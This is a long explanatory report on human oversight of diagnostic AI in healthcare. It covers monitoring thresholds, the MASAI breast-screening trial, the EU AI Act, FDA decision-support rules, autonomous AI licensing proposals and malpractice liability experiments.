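The threshold for switching off the AI should depend on what would replace it. Suppose a hospital's radiologists find 75% of cancers unaided, and the AI's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%. The hospital should look for the cause, but it would miss more cancers if it switched the AI off and had radiologists read alone.

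False alarms are another reason not to suspend the AI too readily. A hospital that applied the rule in the table to 12 successive batches of 100 cancers would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the AI never changed. So it makes sense to set one threshold for investigating the AI and a stricter one for suspending it. Some faults, such as attaching results to the wrong patient, justify suspending it at once.

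### Judging breast screening by its outcomes

The MASAI trial is the best example so far of judging a whole way of working by patient outcomes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four Swedish screening sites to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. The software failed for 342 women, whose mammograms received standard double reading.

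The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years, after a screening that did not detect them. The researchers identified cancers from laboratory reports and the regional cancer registry, so nobody had to decide whether a radiologist or the AI had read a mammogram better. The table combines the earlier results with those in the trial's final publication, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

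| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while doing 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial therefore doesn't establish a reduction, although the Lancet's press release, which ecancer reproduces, says that AI reduces these cancers by 12%. The trial was designed to test for non-inferiority by ruling out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly.

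Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Chance may account for part of the gap. The rest may reflect cancers in the standard group that nobody found within two years. If so, the standard method's true sensitivity was below 73.8%, because that figure excludes those cancers.

Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening anyway. Others may never have caused harm, so finding them may have led to unnecessary treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. But Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to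 be harmless.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. They could see the AI's risk score from the start but were told to finish their own reading before turning on its marks. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, which limited how often they could override the AI in those cases. They could also take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

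MASAI tested a way of combining AI and radiologists, and its results can't show how the AI would have done alone or whether a particular override helped. Gommers says the trial does not support replacing radiologists. The results also come from one country, one version of one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

Screening programmes elsewhere have reported similar gains. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The women were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. England is starting a larger trial with nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

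### Failures that monitoring can miss

Sweden's cancer registry helped MASAI's researchers find cancers that screening had missed. A hospital without such a registry may never hear about most of the patients its AI wrongly cleared.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the AI flags 90. Of the ten it misses, only two return to the same hospital and get the right diagnosis there. The hospital knows of 92 patients with the disease, so it calculates a sensitivity of 98%. If the AI's true sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% and missed patients return at the same rate, the hospital learns of four of the 20 and calculates 95%. It measures a ten-point fall as less than three points, which it could attribute to chance.

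Treatment can distort the count in the opposite direction. If doctors act on a sepsis warning and give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital may record a correct warning as a false alarm.

Even a complete count can miss rare failures. If an AI misreads every patient with an unusual anatomy that affects one person in 5,000, a test on 2,000 patients has a 67% chance of including none of them. If a kind of error doesn't occur in a test on 1,000 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

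Distribution shift is hard to tell apart from ordinary variation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose area under the curve stayed around 0.70 for 19 weeks after launch, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 across periods. A hospital might mistake the gap between the best and worst periods for a sign that the model was failing, but if it looked only at the average, it could miss a real decline at the end.

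Software updates can leave a hospital with too few cases to judge any one version. If the maker updates the mammogram AI every six months, the hospital with 40 cancers a year will see only about 20 per version and have a 37% chance of noticing a fall to 80%. It would do better to keep a set of old mammograms with known outcomes and run each new version on them before using it. If the new version misses cancers that the old one found, the hospital will know the same day. But the set has to stay out of the software's training data, and it needs new cases whenever the hospital changes its scanners.

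Six in ten hospital AI contracts don't require revalidation after a major update, according to *AI Governance Helps Hospitals Turn Stalled Pilots Into Fast-Track ROI*, a Newswire press release about a market research survey. The press release is a weak source for an exact figure, but it is plausible that many contracts lack this requirement.

### How many hospitals monitor their AI

The best figures for the United States come from a 2024 national survey reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 79% monitored or evaluated at least some of their models after installing them, but only 58% did so for all or most models. The remaining hospitals included 18% that didn't know whether anyone did.

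Small and independent hospitals, which would wait longest for enough cases, also monitor their models least. In the survey, 38% of independent hospitals monitored all or most of their models, compared with 62% of hospitals in larger systems. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers, about half of those invited responded, and the question didn't specify what counted as monitoring. The models also included tools for billing and scheduling, so the figures may not reflect how closely hospitals monitor diagnostic AI.

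*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use, none of which reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to continue overseeing the AI after launch. Some of those hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't mention, and IT staff or a committee may do the monitoring instead. Still, the review suggests that clinicians often help choose and test a system but have no defined role once it is running.

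Meanwhile, the use of AI is spreading. In 2025, 55% of US hospitals used it to help interpret medical images (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

### What clinicians can contribute

Clinicians can notice a problem long before it shows up in the statistics. Suppose a radiologist learns that the AI missed two cancers, both in women with breast implants. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are reason enough for the hospital to run the AI on every stored mammogram of a woman with implants and a known outcome. The hospital might have an answer within days.

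Reports like hers will over-represent false alarms, because these come to light sooner than misses. A biopsy soon shows that a flagged nodule was harmless, whereas a cancer the AI missed may turn up a year later in another doctor's clinic. The hospital therefore needs someone, or a simple program, to check each new cancer diagnosis against the AI's earlier outputs for that patient. This check matters most for software like REDMOD, since no radiologist can spot its mistakes by looking at the scan.

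Even when the AI reads scans better than they do, clinicians can also set limits on where it may be used and help decide how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Gastroenterologists, for example, would know to keep polyp software from deciding who needs a biopsy in ulcerative colitis until someone has tested it on those patients. A hospital has to settle how many needless biopsies to accept before it can choose a threshold for flags or a rule for sending doubtful cases to a clinician.

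These contributions matter only if someone acts on them. Bergman told Penn LDI that hospitals should set up an oversight group that can acquire, test, monitor and retire AI tools, and a process for reporting harmful events.

### Licensing an AI like a clinician

Bergman also wants to license some AI systems to treat patients without a clinician reviewing each case, which he proposed in JAMA in April 2026 with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel. Wachter and Emanuel disagree about whether physicians will improve on AI's decisions, but both support licensing. Their reasons, according to an extract in Hodges (2026), *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, are that a shortage of clinicians creates demand for autonomous AI and that existing rules don't suit general-purpose systems that change over time.

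To explain the steps, Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then see a set number of patients under the supervision of clinicians who reviewed its cases, much as a new doctor does in residency. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for specific tasks in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. It would refer serious cases and those outside its scope to a human.

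The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the system. Its certification would bind the states. The clinic or hospital using the AI would also carry responsibility. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard have proposed a similar system with regular assessments and supervised practice (Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*).

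The exam is probably the weakest step. It can rule out an AI that knows too little medicine, but the sepsis model's failure shows that a good score elsewhere is weak evidence of how well an AI will perform on a particular hospital's patients. Exams designed for humans also test for mistakes humans make, so they may not reveal errors specific to AI, such as mistaking a surgical clip for a lesion.

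The supervised period addresses this, but it brings back the problem of case-level oversight. If the AI diagnoses better than the clinicians reviewing it, many of their disagreements with it will be their own mistakes, so a good AI could fail the review while one that shares their errors passes. The regulator could avoid this by judging the AI on what patients turned out to have. That takes more time and more patients, and a rural clinic may not have enough of either.

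A licensed AI also differs from a licensed doctor in how suddenly it can change and how many patients it can harm. An update can change its behaviour overnight, before its licence is next renewed. A flaw in a widely used model could harm patients in hundreds of clinics at once, whereas one doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. Requiring a new test after each major update would help, though it would slow down improvements as well as harmful changes.

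Proposals also differ on who should grant permission. A Utah pilot lets an AI renew prescriptions for stable, long-term conditions. A commentary from Penn LDI questions whether the law allows this and whether it is wise to give a machine authority that has until now required years of training and a licence. Bergman wants states to leave judgements of clinical competence to the federal government. By contrast, the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would guarantee developers a decision within 90 days of a complete application and offer a two-year provisional licence. Ninety days is enough to review existing evidence but not to follow new patients for two years, as MASAI did.

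Others doubt that AI is ready to practise alone. The cardiologist Eric Topol called Emanuel's later case for autonomous AI unproven because the studies it relied on weren't based on real-world medicine (Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing with real patients, but says the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules is holding those studies back. A supervised period could supply some of that evidence if the regulator required developers to follow every patient, including those the AI classed as well.

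## What do the law and the courts ask of the clinician?

Licensing an AI to practise alone, as Bergman proposes, would take new legislation. Under current law, most rules on overseeing diagnostic AI bind the companies that make it and the hospitals that use it. The clinician's legal risk comes mainly from malpractice law, where she may have to defend either accepting an AI's output or overriding it.

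### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act treats most diagnostic AI as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must approve before sale. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The design must let the overseer understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

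Article 26 binds the "deployer", which is usually the hospital. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it and report the problem if it may be dangerous. The article has no rule on reading time, but a hospital that allowed ten seconds per scan would struggle to show that it had given its radiologists the necessary support.

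In the thyroid nodule example, the maker would have to tell the endocrinologist about the AI's known weaknesses, and the hospital would have to train her and let her reject the flag. Neither article obliges her personally to recheck every nodule, although a doctor who runs her own practice could be the deployer and so have the hospital's duties.

Neither article applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed these duties by a year. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A private clinic that buys thyroid software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without either article applying. Software intended for public authorities, which may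 include public hospitals, has to comply by August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

The amendments could also narrow Article 14. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where other product law already protects patients equally well, and in those cases it can limit the maker's duties under the AI Act. It has no such power over Article 26, so the hospital's duties would remain. Machinery makers got a full exemption from direct application of the Act, while medical devices got only this limited mechanism, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*.

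Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to hospitals. Since February 2025 it has required them to do their best to ensure that staff who use AI know enough about it. The July amendments weakened this duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that makers and deployers now only have to support the development of AI literacy, not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A short online course might be enough to comply. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when some of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

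### Can an AI that reads invisible signals comply with Article 14?

On a strict reading, REDMOD would probably fail. A radiologist who sees a normal pancreas could override REDMOD's flags only at random, which is hard to call effective oversight. The maker would have to give her some other way to check the flags.

On a looser reading, the overseer has to understand the system but doesn't have to verify each diagnosis. To interpret a REDMOD flag correctly, she would need to know that it raises the patient's risk of cancer to about 6% but doesn't establish that the patient has it. She could also decide not to use the software after her hospital changed its scanner settings. She can do both without seeing the texture.

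The looser reading fits the wording better. Article 14 requires that overseers be given the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate". It is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With certain exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The article has no such rule for diagnosis, though legislators could have written one if they had wanted a clinician to confirm every AI diagnosis.

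But under the looser reading, a system could comply even if its overseers made its results worse. The pathologists using PulmoFoundation could reject any prediction, and their accuracy was six points below the AI's. The courts are unlikely to settle the question before the article applies to medical devices, though the Commission must publish guidelines on it. To be safe under either reading, a maker could pair its software with a confirmatory test, such as the echocardiogram that follows an EchoNext flag.

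### The US exemption for advice that a clinician can review

American law makes the clinician's ability to check an AI a condition for avoiding regulation. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 29, explains the four conditions:

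1. The software doesn't analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a device such as a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that she doesn't rely primarily on that advice.

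The thyroid AI, REDMOD and EchoNext all fail the first condition, so they are devices no matter how well a clinician can follow their reasoning. Even the interpretable thyroid model that adds up points would be a device if it detected the jagged border from the ultrasound image. If the endocrinologist entered "jagged border" and the software only added the points from a published guideline, it might be exempt. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces a similar FDA example, in which software that suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can be exempt from device rules, but software that gets the findings from the image can't.

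The distinction makes some sense, because a clinician can check a sum more easily than she can check the reading of an image.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed and tested it, and in which groups of patients it is untested or unreliable. The software should also point out a patient's missing or unexpected data. The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a proper review and is more prone to automation bias under pressure. But it hasn't defined "urgent", and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2026 revision left this uncertain. In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of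 heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

The FDA has also said it won't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. A language model that did this from a patient's record could therefore reach clinics without the FDA reviewing its accuracy.

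Clinicians are a major safeguard against errors by such software, but the maker usually doesn't have to show that they catch them. The FDA says only that some developers "may need to perform usability testing". Clinicians can check facts in the record, but in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a model's written reasoning did little to help radiologists reject its wrong diagnoses.

Software that counts as a device doesn't have to meet the fourth condition. The law requires a basis the clinician can review only if the developer wants to avoid FDA review. The FDA cleared EchoNext, for example, after the company tested it on more than 100,000 patients, even though cardiologists can't see what it detects.

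### Diagnostic AI that no clinician has to read

In April 2018 the FDA authorised the software IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. The disease damages blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software advises either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

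A trial took the place of human review. The company's researchers tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They had set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Experts at an independent reading centre provided the reference standard, using more detailed images than the software had. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (90%).

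The authorisation also limited IDx-DR to adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one type of camera. The software prompted staff to retake photographs that were too poor to read. An eye specialist would examine only the patients it flagged, and so could correct the trial's 65 false alarms but not its 25 missed cases, which made up about 4% of the patients it cleared. The advice to test again in a year gave the missed patients some protection, because retinopathy usually gets worse slowly.

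Later US authorisations include two more systems for the same disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, ChestLink received approval in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist if it is highly confident that they are normal. Under this deferral rule, it leaves the others to radiologists, so its dangerous errors are all abnormal X-rays that it reports as normal.

The case for using AI without a human reader is strongest where no reader is available. In 2021 the World Health Organization recommended that tuberculosis programmes could use software in place of human readers for chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes such screening in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. Patients may get a result that no clinician has reviewed. Brown and Yamoah say that these patients aren't told that software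 read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human to check it.

They want programmes to tell patients about the AI and to guarantee them access to a human who can override it. Telling patients is easy. But a clinic days away from the nearest radiologist might be unable to guarantee a human reading, and all five of the tuberculosis systems tested in Dhaka outperformed radiologists. Giving a laboratory test to patients who still have symptoms after an all-clear would probably find more of the missed cases than a human reading would.

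### Liability for following an AI and for overriding it

When a clinician reviews the AI's output, a patient could sue her whichever way she decides, either for ordering a needless biopsy or for delaying cancer treatment.

In both the United States and Germany, a patient claiming negligence generally has to show that the clinician failed to act as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. Showing that the clinician was wrong is not enough by itself. In the United States, a jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, the judge relies heavily on an independent, court-appointed medical expert.

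No reported decision appears to address whether a clinician was negligent in following or overriding a diagnostic AI. Most malpractice cases settle privately or take years, so researchers have studied mock jurors instead.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2025. They gave 1,334 US adults short accounts of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer, and asked them whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table combines figures from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

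| What the jurors read | Against the radiologist, brain bleed | Against the radiologist, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% | about 64% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | about 64% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for overriding a correct AI flag, but they were not significantly more lenient when the radiologist had agreed with a wrong all-clear. Learning the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient. For example, those who read that the AI had found the abnormality were less likely to blame the radiologist if they also learned that half of its flags were false.

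Bernstein thinks people assume AI is nearly perfect and become more sympathetic once they know it isn't. That could explain the effect of learning that half the flags are false. It is less likely to explain the case where the AI also missed the bleed, because a 1% error rate makes the AI sound very good. Jurors in that case may have concluded that the bleed must have been hard to see if such an accurate system missed it.

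That conclusion could be mistaken. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI finds ten of them and raises ten false alarms. Half of its 20 flags are wrong, and so are about 1% of its 980 all-clears. The jurors read these same error rates, yet this AI misses half of all bleeds. A court that hears an AI's error rates should also hear its sensitivity, the share of bleeds it finds. A flag with a 50% chance of being right is a strong reason to investigate a possible brain bleed, so the 50% error rate wouldn't excuse a radiologist who dismissed the flag after a glance.

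In a follow-up experiment in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

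But reading the scan first takes more time, and the review by Liu and colleagues suggests it may reduce how much the AI helps clinicians. A hospital could therefore choose the order that looks best in court and end up with less accurate diagnoses. Nobody knows yet whether a double reading would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

The exact percentages from these experiments probably won't carry over to a courtroom, where jurors would hear days of evidence and discuss it with one another instead of reading a brief written case. But clinicians may respond to the threat of a lawsuit even if they misjudge how large it is. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you".

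This incentive is one-sided. The sceptical reviewer from the thyroid clinic dismissed 43 flags, which spared 40 patients a needless biopsy but missed three cancers. Only the three patients whose cancers she missed have anything to sue her for, and each can point to a flag she rejected. She would be legally safer sending everyone for a biopsy, even if that did patients more harm overall.

### When nobody could have seen the disease

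Jurors judge an ordinary missed tumour with the benefit of hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once somebody points out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it too, and it is then hard to persuade them to excuse the radiologist for missing it.

If REDMOD flags a pancreas that looks normal, the patient's lawyer can use the flag as evidence even though nothing is visible on the scan. This is easier if the hospital keeps a permanent record of the AI's findings with the images, as some do, according to *Radiologist burnout*. The case would then depend on whether the radiologist responded reasonably to a 6% risk of cancer. She might have a good defence if she arranged a follow-up scan, but a poor one if she dismissed the flag because she saw nothing. That seems fair, because it judges her on a decision she could make well.

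### Does the law discourage doctors from using AI?

Price and other legal scholars have suggested that malpractice law could make doctors reluctant to follow unusual AI recommendations, since courts tend to favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

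Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults gave doctors who accepted it an average rating of 5.5 and those who rejected it 4.7. German physicians' average ratings were 6.0 and 5.3. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, all three groups rated doctors who accepted it and those who rejected it similarly. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law isn't necessarily a barrier to using AI.

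The result for German physicians is less certain than it sounds. The confidence interval for the unusual dose includes an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting the AI's advice, almost as large as the difference found for the standard dose. These physicians might therefore favour following the AI whichever dose it recommends. The experiment also concerned treatment, where guidelines define the standard dose. No guideline can establish whether a particular nodule is cancerous, so a court would have to judge how the endocrinologist reached her decision.

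Doctors may eventually face claims for not using AI. *Beyond Automation* proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a proven AI tool is established and available enough that a patient can reasonably expect a doctor to use it. Breast screening in Sweden could reach that point before thyroid ultrasound does, given the results of the MASAI trial.

### Who else could be liable?

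In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of European radiologists thought the radiologist would be responsible when AI causes harm, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. A 2020 article, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reported that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable, because a human made the final decision. It seems fair that developers should pay when their software is at fault, but if courts are still reluctant to make them, keeping a clinician in the loop protects the developer even when the clinician has no realistic chance of catching the error.

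A new European product liability directive will soon make claims against developers easier. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim for a defect without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The patient will still have to prove that the software was defective, and one missed cancer isn't enough, since even a very good AI misses some.

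The American Medical Association holds that developers of AI that works without a clinician should accept liability for misdiagnosis and carry insurance. The company behind IDx-DR agreed to do so. Liability gives developers a reason to keep their software accurate, and they have much more control over its accuracy than a family doctor does.

### Should regulators count on clinicians?

Price argues that they shouldn't. His case, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises it, begins with faults that a clinician is badly placed to detect. One algorithm for finding pneumonia on X-rays did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital instead of signs of disease. The racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020,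 and a doctor can't correct for a gap in the data that she doesn't know about. Toro-Tobon and colleagues complain in the BMJ that clinician review shifts responsibility from developers to doctors.

In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians a clear and limited role, with training and continued support. For example, a hospital could ask the endocrinologist to confirm that the ultrasound image is good enough and belongs to the right patient, and to add facts the AI lacks. The hospital would not expect her to discover that the AI reports cysts too often.

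In the long term, he wants the FDA and other bodies to evaluate AI on the assumption that nobody with specialist knowledge will check it. Developers would test it with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts would audit random samples of its work after it went on sale. AI that passed could serve places with few specialists. The FDA handled IDx-DR similarly, and the licensing proposal would extend the idea to AI that treats patients.

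The experiments on overrides support Price, at least for AI that is clearly more accurate than the clinicians reviewing it. But his long-term plan could fail if the tests are too easy. Regulators may already approve weak software because they assume that a doctor will catch its errors. They may also approve it because it passed a test on unrepresentative patients, and then no doctor would be there to notice the errors. Removing the clinician, even if she is an imperfect check, would be premature until the AI has passed a demanding test on the kind of patients it will be used for.

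There is also a case for keeping a human responsible however good the AI becomes. *Beyond Automation* argues that medicine involves deciding what should be done for a particular person in a particular situation, as well as what is true. Brown and Yamoah add that whoever makes a decision is usually accountable for it, so patients may have nobody to turn to if no human makes the decision. Neither argument requires the responsible person to reread the scan. *Beyond Automation* also insists that having a human present isn't enough for meaningful oversight.

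Price's proposals are compatible with this if the law divides responsibility according to what each party can control. The clinic should answer for photographing the wrong patient's eyes, the software's maker for missing obvious retinopathy in a good photograph, and the doctor for failing to refer a patient whom the software flagged. Responsibility would still be hard to divide in some cases, such as when the staff should have retaken a blurred photograph and the software should have rejected it.
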